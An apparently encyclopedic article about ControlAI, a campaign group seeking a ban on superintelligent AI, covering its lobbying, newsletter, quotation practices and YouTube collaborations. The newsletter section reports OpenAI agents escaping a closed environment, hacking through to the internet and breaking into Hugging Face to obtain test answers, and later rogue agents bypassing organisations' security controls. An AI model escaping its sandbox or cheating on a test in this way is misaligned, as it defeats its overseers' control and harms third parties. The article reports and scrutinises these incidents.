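# ControlAI's newsletter, videos, advertising and social media

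## ControlAI, its channels and its choice of a single message

ControlAI is a London-based non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti founded it in October 2023 and leads it as chief executive. It had fewer than 15 people in 2025. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that tax law allows to lobby. In Britain it is a non-profit but not a registered charity. Donors therefore get no tax relief in either country, as Miotti, Amadori and Alfour tell potential funders in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*.

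Much of ControlAI's work is lobbying. Its staff brief lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany, and write draft laws. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Lobbying works better when voters care about the subject, so ControlAI also publishes for the general public.

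ControlAI publishes a weekly newsletter that rounds up AI news. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, lists Tolga Bilge and Miotti as the newsletter's authors. Staff also post on social media, run a YouTube channel, buy advertising and help independent creators make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) named ControlAI as one of several AI safety organisations now courting science educators and people who already post about AI. The main site has moved from a .com to a .org domain, and the newsletter from its own .news domain to a blog section of the .org site, so older articles cite the old addresses.

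Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), usually means AI that outmatches humans at every task. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, instead defines it by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A reader who accepts that definition has nearly accepted that no government could restrain such a system. Extinction risk is the risk that AI kills all humans, as distinct from harms such as job loss or deepfakes. People in the field often write "x-risk", short for existential risk. The CAIS statement is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signatories, which includes the chief executives of leading AI companies.

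### Why awareness comes first

The case for addressing the public rests on a view of how governments make decisions. Miotti and colleagues argue that a country pushing for a ban would have to slow down general-purpose AI, give up economic and military advantages, and pay for whatever mix of inducements and penalties brought reluctant countries in. The executive branch would do the negotiating, but they say that executives seldom take bold positions unprompted, and that ministers and officials respond to colleagues and family, the news, the legislature, polls, and the likely result of the next election. The pressure therefore has to come from many directions at once. If only a small faction asks for a ban, Miotti and colleagues expect "a strong immune reaction" against the faction.

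They think wide concern would still not be enough. Because a ban requires giving up so much, everyone involved will be tempted by some easier half-measure. In their view, people will resist that temptation only if they believe humanity's survival depends on nobody building superintelligence. People who merely dislike AI, or vaguely sense that it is dangerous, would settle for less. The result would be "weak, unfocused policies" that leave the development of superintelligence untouched.

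They argue that the obstacle is ignorance rather than disagreement. When they wrote, ControlAI's staff had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and in most of those meetings the lawmaker had not heard of the CAIS statement or had anyone explain extinction risk before. They blame the experts. They say many researchers at AI companies worry in private but keep quiet or understate their concerns in public. Their strongest example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether that remark had been about jobs, Altman talked about employment and did not correct the misreading.

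Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's lobbying plan, describes a pipeline of attention, information, persuasion and action in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). ControlAI gets attention from lay people through adverts and from politicians through cold emails. It skips persuasion, which Alfour calls "literally the easiest step", arguing that people who learn they might die do not need to be persuaded to care.

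The evidence for that claim comes almost entirely from lawmakers. Andrea Miotti (2026) reports that about half of the UK lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs go on to support its campaign statement. In the thread under *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, a commenter whom others call David thought a signature was not good evidence that a lawmaker had understood and cared. By David's count, only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and a separate motion that February had drawn 33 MPs without ControlAI's pipeline. David also looked up five signatories at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, David found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or data centres and the climate.

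Five is a tiny sample, but this is the right thing to check. If it is typical, many of the signatures express the general unease about AI that Miotti and colleagues consider insufficient and sometimes harmful. The statement's wording doesn't settle whether they do, because it mentions extinction but asks the UK for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is much less than a ban. Another commenter in the thread seems right that attention and information may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that a law that stops companies from making large amounts of money requires people to accept the worldview behind it. Alfour replied that the group plans to work up through increasingly difficult public political acts, and would welcome a better account of which acts count as real. The plan is reasonable, but it implies that the harder acts, where persuasion might matter,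 are mostly still ahead.

Lawmakers in a briefing sit through a conversation and can ask questions, unlike members of the public who scroll past an advert on their phones. A good conversion rate in meetings is therefore also weak evidence of how well the same message works in adverts.

### One message only

ControlAI therefore tells its staff to publicise only the extinction risk from superintelligence and the ways to prevent it, not other AI harms. If people at ControlAI spend time promoting topics such as job loss, AI ethics or autonomous weapons, Miotti and colleagues write, "we consider this a failure". ControlAI applies the same rule when it counts results. For example, it counts a lawmaker's public declaration only if the declaration explicitly refers to extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence. It wants measures that a new graduate could pursue without drifting towards an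 easier subject.

Alfour's post calls the drift they fear the Spectre. It is a habit in the AI safety community of doing respectable things (technical evaluations, think-tank papers, awareness campaigns that leave out extinction) instead of telling people plainly what one is afraid of. Miotti gives a second, more political reason. A coalition that banned superintelligence might include people who want to ban many other technologies, and Miotti would regard their rise as a bad outcome, though a better one than extinction. Keeping the message narrow is one way to avoid strengthening them.

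Miotti and colleagues cite the environmental movement as a warning. They argue that it gathered anyone with warm feelings about nature, became entangled with anti-capitalist politics, and ended up opposing nuclear power and other things that would have helped with climate change. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, because climate campaigners rallied a patchwork of groups by tying immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told the publication that a key lesson was diversity of strategy and tactics. A movement can be diverse while one group within it sticks to a single message, so Rogers's point counts more against Alfour's wish that the other organisations adopt ControlAI's rule than against ControlAI following it.

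Survey evidence is more awkward for the rule. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the danger but objects to opening with it. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as communication about existential risk increased. A fall across whole populations cannot show whether the people who heard the extinction message became more or less worried, and the essay credits ControlAI with winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians by using it. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public only needs to be told about the danger.

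### The campaigns before the rule

Before it settled on a single message, ControlAI ran three successive campaigns between October 2023 and the middle of 2024. Only one of them focused on the most powerful future systems.

That campaign concerned the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The large AI companies were then promoting "Responsible Scaling Policies", their own written commitments to add safeguards as their models became more capable. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI's retrospective account, describes the policies as a licence to keep building stronger models without real limits. The group's publicity already mentioned extinction. The banner on its X account paired a picture of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, with a one-in-four chance of human extinction, a stronger claim than Amodei had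 made.

ControlAI takes credit for making AI a front-page topic among UK journalists, for keeping any endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, and for the prime minister's refusal to use the term when asked. It also lists as an achievement a speech in which the prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk. All of this may have happened without ControlAI causing it. A government that hosts a world summit on AI safety will get AI onto front pages by itself, and the group offers no evidence that separates its own influence from everyone else's. Alfour later expressed the same doubt about the conventional methods ControlAI first used in its longer campaign on superintelligence, admitting it was hard to know "how instrumental we were". The doubt applies at least as strongly to what ControlAI did in its first weeks.

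A second, short campaign opposed exemptions for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run) in the European Union's AI Act. The third ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and did not concern superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* describes a proposal to ban non-consensual AI-generated voices, images and videos that a reasonable person would mistake for real. The ban would cover the whole supply chain, not only the person who makes the fake. The campaign page said that "Deepfakes can steal your face, your voice, and your identity", and that one photo or ten seconds of audio was enough to make one. ControlAI reports that 64 UK legislators endorsed the policy, that a motion in the Scottish Parliament supported the group by name, and that it assembled a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the field of AI risk. It also produced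 draft bills for the US and the UK. Endorsements are easier to check than influence over a communiqué, but ControlAI's list of results includes no enacted law.

The deepfakes campaign collected 64 endorsements in about seven months, or roughly nine a month. The extinction campaign collected just over 110 in the fourteen months to January 2026, or roughly eight a month. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns differed in staff, methods and what they asked legislators to sign. Still, it suggests that policy experts were wrong to warn Alfour that extinction was unmentionable. It also gives no sign that the extinction message wins signatures faster than a campaign on a more familiar harm.

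ControlAI narrowed its focus at the end of 2024. Miotti and colleagues say they remain proud of the deepfakes work but, after refining their thinking, decided to deal only with extinction risk. Alfour puts more weight on money, saying that ControlAI ran the short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise" and afterwards raised enough for a sustained campaign on superintelligence. The current home page still includes an NBC News article about watermarks and deepfakes among its press coverage.

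### The dispute over honesty

The deepfakes campaign is also the main example in a dispute about the group's candour. In the thread under Alfour's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI safety takes place, criticised the campaign page as misleading. Habryka thought it greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, relied on cherry-picked statistics, and offered mood instead of argument. Habryka also guessed that the people at ControlAI were acting in bad faith, and that they had never thought deepfakes were especially terrible but took up the issue because regulation of any kind might slow AI down.

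Alfour denied that the campaign misled anyone. He replied that the page did contain arguments, in language meant for the public, and that the full case was in the accompanying policy report. Habryka did not name a statistic that ControlAI had cherry-picked, and the passage Alfour quoted in defence lists things deepfakes can do but not how often they happen. A reader therefore cannot tell from the exchange which passages, if any, exaggerated the problem, or by how much.

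In a later thread, Miotti quotes a broader accusation that the leadership has been "quite consistently deceptive" and has engaged in "strategic conflation of AI existential risk", presumably with nearer harms such as deepfakes. The words appear to come from Habryka, whom Miotti accuses elsewhere in the same replies of making vague accusations for years. Miotti responded with a list of dated examples. In 2023, Miotti wrote an article in TIME calling for international coordination against extinction risk. That September, Connor Leahy, now the group's US director, addressed the House of Lords on extinction from AGI (AI that matches human abilities across the board), and in October spoke in a Cambridge Union debate on whether AI is an existential threat. Two long documents, *The Compendium* and *A Narrow Path*, came out in October 2024. The remaining examples, dated from October 2025 to May 2026,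 are parliamentary testimony in Canada, television interviews and more articles.

The list does refute the strongest form of the charge, since people hiding their fear of extinction would not have announced it in TIME and the House of Lords. It is weaker evidence about the deepfakes campaign, which took place entirely between October 2023 and October 2024, a period for which the list has no entries, though Miotti offers it as a few examples and not a full record. The early entries are also statements by individuals, one of them made before ControlAI existed, whereas Habryka complained about what a campaign told the public. In its own summary of that campaign, ControlAI names sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation as the harms at issue, but not extinction. There is no record of how many of the 64 legislators knew what the organisers feared most.

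In the same thread, Alfour argues that many people rightly think it dishonest to believe in extinction risk, work in AI policy, and not make the belief abundantly clear. A deepfakes campaign run by people with that belief seems dishonest by this standard, and Alfour comes close to agreeing, describing the early campaigns in the post as time spent in the Spectre's grasp. The evidence on motive is thinner, and the three accounts of it could all be true. Miotti and colleagues call the campaign sincere, Alfour mentions funding, and Habryka guesses that it reflected a wish to slow AI by any available means.

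Little evidence supports the charge of conflation for the period since the end of 2024. The statement that lawmakers sign mentions extinction in its first sentence, and the group's home page leads with it.

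## Writing the newsletter and posts: how AI company leaders are quoted

ControlAI's home page opens with what "top experts say", and much of the group's other writing also relies on other people's authority. Its staff look for warnings from people with impressive titles, ideally the heads of AI companies, and quote them to readers who may never have heard of ControlAI.

ControlAI publishes its longer texts in a free weekly newsletter on Substack, a platform for publishing by email. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, counted 167 issues by early November 2026, slightly more than one a week over about three years. Besides the regular authors, Bilge and Miotti, Reletter lists Alfour, Leahy, Alex Amadori and Max Winga, who works on the group's communications and its contacts with video creators.

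The newsletter claimed more than 121,000 subscribers on its front page on 20 March 2026, according to a copy that Longterm Wiki saved that day. That is large for the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* lists over 23,000 on its front page, and the Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter puts its readership at more than 60,000 in the issue *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026).

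None of these figures counts readers. Subscriber figures count email addresses, and ControlAI's website uses one form to sign people up for campaign updates, ways to get involved and the weekly news, so some subscribers presumably wanted only one of the three. The mailing list, which includes everyone who gets any email from ControlAI, is counted separately. Reletter shows what appear to be between 74 and 146 likes on each of the five latest issues. That is very few compared with 121,000, though most people who read an email never press a like button.

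### One issue taken apart

*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an issue that Miotti co-wrote, starts from a Financial Times report of August 2026 that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether new models had crossed the danger thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, its scheme for rating risky abilities. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top rating, in one of its models. The subtitle pairs this increased danger with the loss of the team that measured it.

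After only two paragraphs, Bilge and Miotti ask worried readers to contact their lawmakers with ControlAI's online tools. The link is tagged with the name of the newsletter issue, so ControlAI can tell which email a visitor came from. They don't mention until after this request that OpenAI directly denied the Financial Times report. They link to the denial and give the newspaper's basis for the story, "multiple people familiar with the move". They also hedge the subtitle with "reportedly". But a reader who clicks the link as soon as it appears will not yet have read that the central fact is in dispute.

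Bilge and Miotti source their claims about OpenAI well, linking to at least five of the company's own documents and to the Financial Times, The Verge, CNBC and Fortune. Their general claims about AI have thinner support. They link to an earlier issue of their own newsletter for the claim that AIs can increasingly tell when somebody is testing them, and they give no link for the claim that people understand "almost nothing" about the numbers inside a model.

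Bilge and Miotti's best inference is that testing an AI agent means running it, so a sufficiently capable one can do damage before anybody decides whether to release it. This is their reply to companies, which often say they will test a model and release it only if it is safe. An incident earlier that summer supports them, whatever one thinks about extinction. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, hacked through the company's systems to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI first said the agents were undergoing a security evaluation. Bilge and Miotti update that account with a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, who said that many of the agents were in training at the time.

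The argument for the headline is weaker. After arguing that nobody is prepared for superintelligence, Bilge and Miotti write that OpenAI "has admitted as much". OpenAI had said only that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking ability, that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it improved security, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Pausing to improve security amounts to conceding that the security was not good enough for those models, but not that the world is unprepared for something much more powerful. The pause is some evidence that a safeguard worked. Bilge and Miotti say OpenAI had no choice, which may also be true.

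### Why ControlAI quotes the companies

ControlAI cares that the admission comes from OpenAI itself. A stranger has little reason to believe a group whose job is to warn about AI. But when the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, the warning seems to go against the speaker's interest, since it could frighten customers and invite regulation. Lawyers give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. The reader then only has to trust ControlAI to have quoted correctly.

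On X and Bluesky, ControlAI's staff compress this into a sentence or two, often with a short interview clip. The posts usually give the speaker's title and name, followed by a warning. In one Bluesky post, ControlAI (2025) introduced Geoffrey Hinton as "AI godfather and Nobel Prize winner" and reported his view that AI companies care much more about racing each other than about humanity's survival. In another from the same week, Hinton predicts that countries will collaborate to prevent an AI takeover "'cause nobody wants that", which supports a different part of ControlAI's case, that an international ban is feasible. Hinton does not run an AI company, so these posts rely on his expertise rather than on any reluctance to give the warning.

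ControlAI also keeps longer collections. Its *Projects* page dates *What leaders say about AI*, a set of quotations, to September 2024, and *Artificial Guarantees*, a more hostile companion, to January 2025. *Artificial Guarantees* contrasts statements by AI companies, labelled "What They Say", with their later conduct, labelled "What They Do".

One of the better pairs contrasts a statement that Anthropic will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company advertised as raising "the industry bar for intelligence". The launch broke that promise if Anthropic made it, but ControlAI only paraphrases the statement. Readers would need the original wording to know whether Anthropic was making a commitment or describing its intentions at the time.

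Other pairs are not contradictions. Altman said that AI development going badly would mean "lights out for all of us", and later that AGI would change the world "much less than we think". The first describes the worst case and the second what he expected, so he could have believed both. Several entries contrast a call for regulation with lobbying against particular rules in California or the EU. People who want regulation can sincerely think a given bill is a poor one, though the contrast looks bad.

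Later evidence supports the collection's theme more firmly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a review for the Future of Life Institute, whose panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The institute is not neutral, and its chair accused the companies in the same release of "sprinting toward a cliff". But a promise to stop at a stated threshold is specific enough that anyone can compare the old text with the new.

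### What a warning from a chief executive proves

A quotation from an AI company's chief executive about extinction is decent evidence that the worry is not fringe among people who build AI. It is much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Running an AI company gives a person an early view of what the models can do, but no special method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A one-line post also rarely has room for the speaker's reasoning.

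AI company leaders may also benefit from the warnings they give. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that they did in 2023, when politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and laws such as the EU's AI Act threatened profits. It says talk of future catastrophe made present harms look small and let the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control their creations. As evidence, it points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models that March, but none of them observed it.

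That evidence fits another explanation equally well. An executive who fears the technology but expects rivals to carry on would also keep building, and Hinton's remark about racing describes companies in roughly that position. The theory that warnings are hype best explains vague warnings that come with an offer to manage the danger. It is a weaker explanation for warnings from Hinton, who has no AI product to promote, or from an executive who says that a particular kind of system should never exist.

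It matters to ControlAI whether the executives it quotes are sincere, because only sincere warnings give any support to a ban meant to prevent extinction. ControlAI could still point out that closer oversight would be justified either way, since executives who mean what they say are knowingly risking everyone's lives, and those who don't are misleading the public about their own product.

### Checking a quotation

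Anyone can test one of these quotations in four steps:

1. Find the original text or recording, since a clip or a post about it is only a lead.
2. Note the date, and what job the speaker had then.
3. Look for conditions. Which systems did the speaker mean, and how confident was the speaker?
4. Read or listen to what came next.

ControlAI's most useful quotation from Altman comes from a February 2015 blog essay, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a 2026 ControlAI post, quotes the line correctly and keeps the "probably". Altman narrowed the claim somewhat in the next sentence, adding that other threats, such as an engineered virus, seemed more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human. The date is a bigger problem, because OpenAI did not exist until that December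 and Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. The line is good evidence of what Altman believed, but Altman was not the head of an AI company when he wrote it.

ControlAI has also posted that Altman "restates" the line. This means he said it again on a later occasion, which the 2015 essay cannot show. A reader needs the later recording to check whether Altman repeated the ranking or merely agreed that AI is dangerous. ControlAI itself argues in *Artificial Guarantees* that Altman's later remarks moved away from the early warnings, which is a reason to be careful with "restates". The 2026 post uses "called", which is safer.

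The same sentence of that post contains a looser claim, that Altman "acknowledges" an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This seems to refer to the CAIS statement, which Altman signed, but that statement names the two risks together as priorities without calling them equally large. ControlAI's home page attributes the same comparison to "top experts".

The post about Suleyman represents his view more accurately. On 11 November 2025 ControlAI (2025) reported on Bluesky that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thought it "very dangerous" to build AIs that outsmart humans and are capable of "self-improvement, complete autonomy, or independent goal setting". In Suleyman's view, nobody should ever build them. The post includes all of his conditions, but a hurried reader could still wrongly conclude that he opposes superintelligence in general. Earlier that month he had announced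 a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

The word "or" is worth checking against the recording. If Suleyman meant that any one of the three properties is enough, he was condemning the self-improving AI that, as ControlAI points out elsewhere, both Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build. If he meant all three together, his remark covers far fewer systems.

The third case is a headline from about the start of October 2026, "Breaking: OpenAI's Rogue AIs Hit Over 100 Organizations". OpenAI had written that it had notified over 100 organisations about "activity that met our notification criteria". According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI sends a notice when a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services, and when in doubt it errs on the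 side of sending one. OpenAI added that a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed", or that anyone's system was compromised. The activity ranged from bypassing access controls to "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's websites.

The Australian case shows that an organisation could receive a notice without being hit. Zahn reports that OpenAI notified four government bodies there. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to one portal, which publishes Medicare statistics, and that the agents' dealings with several other government sites involved public information. Australia may not be representative, and OpenAI had its own reasons to choose mild words. But the word "hit" counts every notified organisation as a victim.

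Other outlets did not use it. The headline of a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), used "alerts", and TechSpot used "receive warnings". ControlAI's first sentence is closer to the facts than its headline, because it gives the number as organisations notified and then quotes OpenAI's criterion. But its phrase "attacks on them or otherwise harmful activity" is still stronger than what OpenAI said.

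The use of "rogue" is less clear-cut. The word appears in four of the five latest headlines that Reletter lists. Reuters and TechSpot used it too, though Goncalves De Oliviera urges scepticism about the whole narrative in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*. One ControlAI headline stretches the word to cover agents that did what criminals told them to do. Under "Rogue AI Agents Attack Indian Organizations", the newsletter reports a warning from India's cybersecurity agency about attacks by AI agents, and attributes some of the attacks to criminals who used the agents deliberately.

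### The pause that Anthropic did not call for

In 2026 ControlAI corrected a reporting error that was convenient for it. Anthropic had published a post about AI systems that improve other AI systems, and news outlets around the world reported that the company was urging a global pause in AI development. ControlAI pointed out that Anthropic had written only that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow down or pause. It made the same point about an OpenAI post published a few days later, and told its readers to "look at the source material".

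The correction is accurate, but making it meant giving up a headline that would have been very useful to a campaigner, one saying that a leading AI company had asked to be stopped. The correction also suited ControlAI in one respect, because the group argues that companies will not lead a slowdown and that governments must act. Supporters who thought Anthropic was already leading one might have relaxed.

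ControlAI was less careful with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whom CNN had interviewed about the post. It wrote that Clark, when asked about the downside of self-improving AI, sidestepped the loss of human control and talked about verification and trust. In the forum thread under *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a commenter who had checked the interview replied that Clark ended his answer by discussing loss of control. ControlAI also quoted Clark's reply to a question about a pause, "We're going to keep building it." According to the commenter, it left out the rest of the answer, in which Clark talked about taking a foot off the gas pedal. The fourth check is meant to catch this failure, which occurred in a post that urged readers to consult the originals.

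The commenter also objected to ControlAI's accusation that the companies had made "no concrete commitments", because Anthropic's post had ended with a promise to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results. The commenter agreed that this was much weaker than a commitment to pause. Someone else in the thread disputed the charge of vagueness, arguing that wanting the option to pause later is a clear position, and a reasonable one for people who do not think a pause now would be good.

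ControlAI's explanation of the companies' behaviour also fits poorly with its usual method. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI express vague concern on purpose, to placate worried employees, journalists and politicians while they promise investors speed. If that is right, many of their warnings are public relations, and readers should not treat them as reluctant admissions. ControlAI responds to this problem by telling readers to judge the companies by actions and "unequivocal statements". By that rule, Altman's 2015 sentence still carries some weight, but his signature on the CAIS statement carries rather less because it committed OpenAI to nothing in particular.

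## Reaching viewers on YouTube: ControlAI's own channel and work with creators

ControlAI's newsletter and posts mostly reach people who already follow the group. To reach others by video, it has used its own YouTube channel and worked with creators who already have an audience. The videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of a Washington Post article from April 2026. A single paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

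Each of those two videos had roughly 200 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel. They are probably among its biggest successes. Without prices or an average for all the collaborations, nobody can say what a typical view costs. But even a much smaller video, David Goldenberg's *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*, had far more views than the channel's 8,000. It appeared on the channel MinuteEarth with a link to ControlAI's campaign and had 48,970 views at an early count, made no later than October 2025.

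Miotti told the Washington Post that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public", and that much of the public now gets its information from creators. He has also said that ControlAI is trying to build common knowledge of the danger, so that people know about it and know that others do too. Unlike a private briefing, a video with a million views does a little of this, because viewers can see the count. But the audience still belongs to the creator, and ControlAI keeps only the viewers who follow a link to its website and then sign up or write to a lawmaker.

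### Finding creators

Besides established science channels, ControlAI can draw on newer creators from the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, whose fellows must devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the first round produced more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows got funding, contracts or partnerships from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and other groups. The round had only a dozen or so fellows, so at least four funders shared seven or eight people, and the programme has not yet given ControlAI many creators.

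Creators also choose their own subjects. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts on TikTok mainly about how AI affects work and jobs, a topic ControlAI forbids its own staff to promote. Her audience is about 70% women. Videos that AI safety groups support don't always mention the worst forecasts, and some cover how to measure AI progress or odd behaviour in existing systems. A creator who strictly followed ControlAI's single-message rule might lose the audience that made the collaboration worthwhile.

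### A script written with the sponsor

Arthur Frost, a writer for the animation channel Rational Animations, wrote the script for its 2025 video *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* with ControlAI's Miotti. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, the long document on extinction risk that Miotti had co-written the year before, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds. At the end of the video, the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI" for their support and sends viewers to the group's website.

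The narrator begins by drawing a line of AI ability over time. In 2019 GPT-2 could answer short factual questions, in 2022 GPT-3.5 could write simple software, and by 2025 models could pass PhD-level exams. If the line continues, AI can eventually design better AI without human help. Progress then speeds up because each generation builds a more capable one, a process called recursive self-improvement. AI passes human ability, then that of all humans together, and finally approaches the limits set by physics.

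Humans die in this story as a side effect. People who clear an anthill to build a skyscraper don't hate ants, and a vastly more capable AI that didn't care about people might use up what they need to live. The narrator says nobody knows how to make such an AI want what people want. Today's imperfect methods are used on systems weak enough for people to catch them lying. The narrator proposes stopping, or at least slowing down, until institutions and science are ready.

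Frost and Miotti reply to two common doubts about the upward line. They answer the claim that AI doesn't really think by saying that what matters is which tasks it can do, and the claim that progress will hit a wall by saying that people have wrongly predicted walls for years. Both replies are good, and AI has kept improving since. But they spend far more of the script on how capable AI could become than on why nobody could control it, and many people who accept the first part of the argument reject the second.

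The script also contains a mathematical mistake. The narrator says that fundamental principles of computation suggest a large enough model could do any intellectual task that humans can, and the universal approximation theorem appears on screen. In a standard form, the theorem is that for any continuous function *f* on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any error ε > 0, some neural network *g* satisfies |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε for every input *x* in the set.

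Commenters on the published script pointed out that this has little to do with whether AI will match humans. Polynomials have the same property, and so does a big enough table of stored answers. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, or that a network trained on some examples will do well on new ones. The number of neurons needed might also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which would make the network no more practical than the table. One commenter suggested arguing instead that a neural network of reasonable size can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can do efficiently.

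The commenter who first called the use of the theorem dishonest soon withdrew the word and attributed it to a misunderstanding. Someone from Rational Animations later agreed that the criticism was broadly correct and called the error an honest mistake, though the script's main author still disagreed. The main argument does not need the theorem, because it depends on the trend in what AI can do. The mistake is more worrying for what it suggests about the review process. Rational Animations puts scripts and storyboards through several rounds of feedback, and ControlAI added its own, but the theorem still appeared in the video.

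Another mistake was the claim that the founders of "every top AI company" had spoken out about extinction. A commenter said they knew of no such statement from Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rational Animations replied that it had written the line before DeepSeek counted as a top company and had forgotten to change it.

The ending drew a different kind of objection. One commenter wished the video had closed by explaining generally what people can do about the danger, instead of asking them to join one organisation. Viewers trust Rational Animations, and the link extends some of that trust to whatever ControlAI publishes later. The commenter was thinking of ControlAI's deepfakes campaign, but said the same policy should apply to nearly any organisation. A general ending would have aged better, but it would have given viewers less to do, and ControlAI makes these videos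 largely to get people to act.

### Subscribers, views and minutes

ControlAI says it has worked on 14 videos with creators "totaling 20+ million subscribers". That figure is the sum of the channels' subscriber counts, so someone who subscribes to several of the channels is counted several times. Most subscribers never open a given video, but people who don't subscribe may watch it, so the number of viewers could in principle be higher or lower than the total.

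In practice it is likely to be much lower. SciShow has more than 8 million subscribers, and its sponsored episode had 1.8 million views by April 2026, or about 22 for every 100 subscribers. MinuteEarth has 3.2 million subscribers, 40% as many as SciShow, but its video's early view count was less than 3% of SciShow's, or about 1.5 views for every 100 subscribers. That count has probably grown since.

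View counts are also a poor measure of attention, since some viewers leave within a minute. Those viewers would miss the request to visit ControlAI at the very end of the Rational Animations video. Goldenberg's description for MinuteEarth avoids this problem by putting the campaign link on its first line.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to measure attention better in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They estimated the minutes people spent watching, adjusted them for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and how well it matched what they thought worth saying, and divided by the cost. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts the three adjustments but calls viewer-minutes "the wrong proxy" if the aim is to make people act. This criticism seems right for ControlAI, which gains more from a short video that gets a thousand people to write to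 lawmakers than from a long one that a million people enjoy but don't act on.

### Influence and disclosure

In October 2025, SciShow released *We've Lost Control of AI*, an episode presented by Hank Green. A software professional who has worked in the field since the 1980s attacked it in a video called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, then criticized the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill as well in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. Like AlgorithmWatch, the critic regards warnings of extinction from AI as industry propaganda that distracts the public from present harms, and names ControlAI as the sponsor of some of it.

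One of the critic's more specific complaints is that SciShow quoted the CAIS statement but left out a call for international "red lines" on AI. The critic lists eleven Nobel Prize recipients who signed only the red-lines call, so the call is a fair example of expert opinion that the episode could have used. Leaving it out fits ControlAI's preference for one message, but any writer working on an episode about losing control of AI might naturally have done the same, so the omission doesn't show that the sponsor interfered.

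The critic also objects to Green's use of an Anthropic safety test in which the company had disabled its model's safeguards. Testers do this for a good reason, to learn what the model could do for somebody who got around the safeguards. But viewers need to know that the safeguards were off, or they will think the test describes the product they use.

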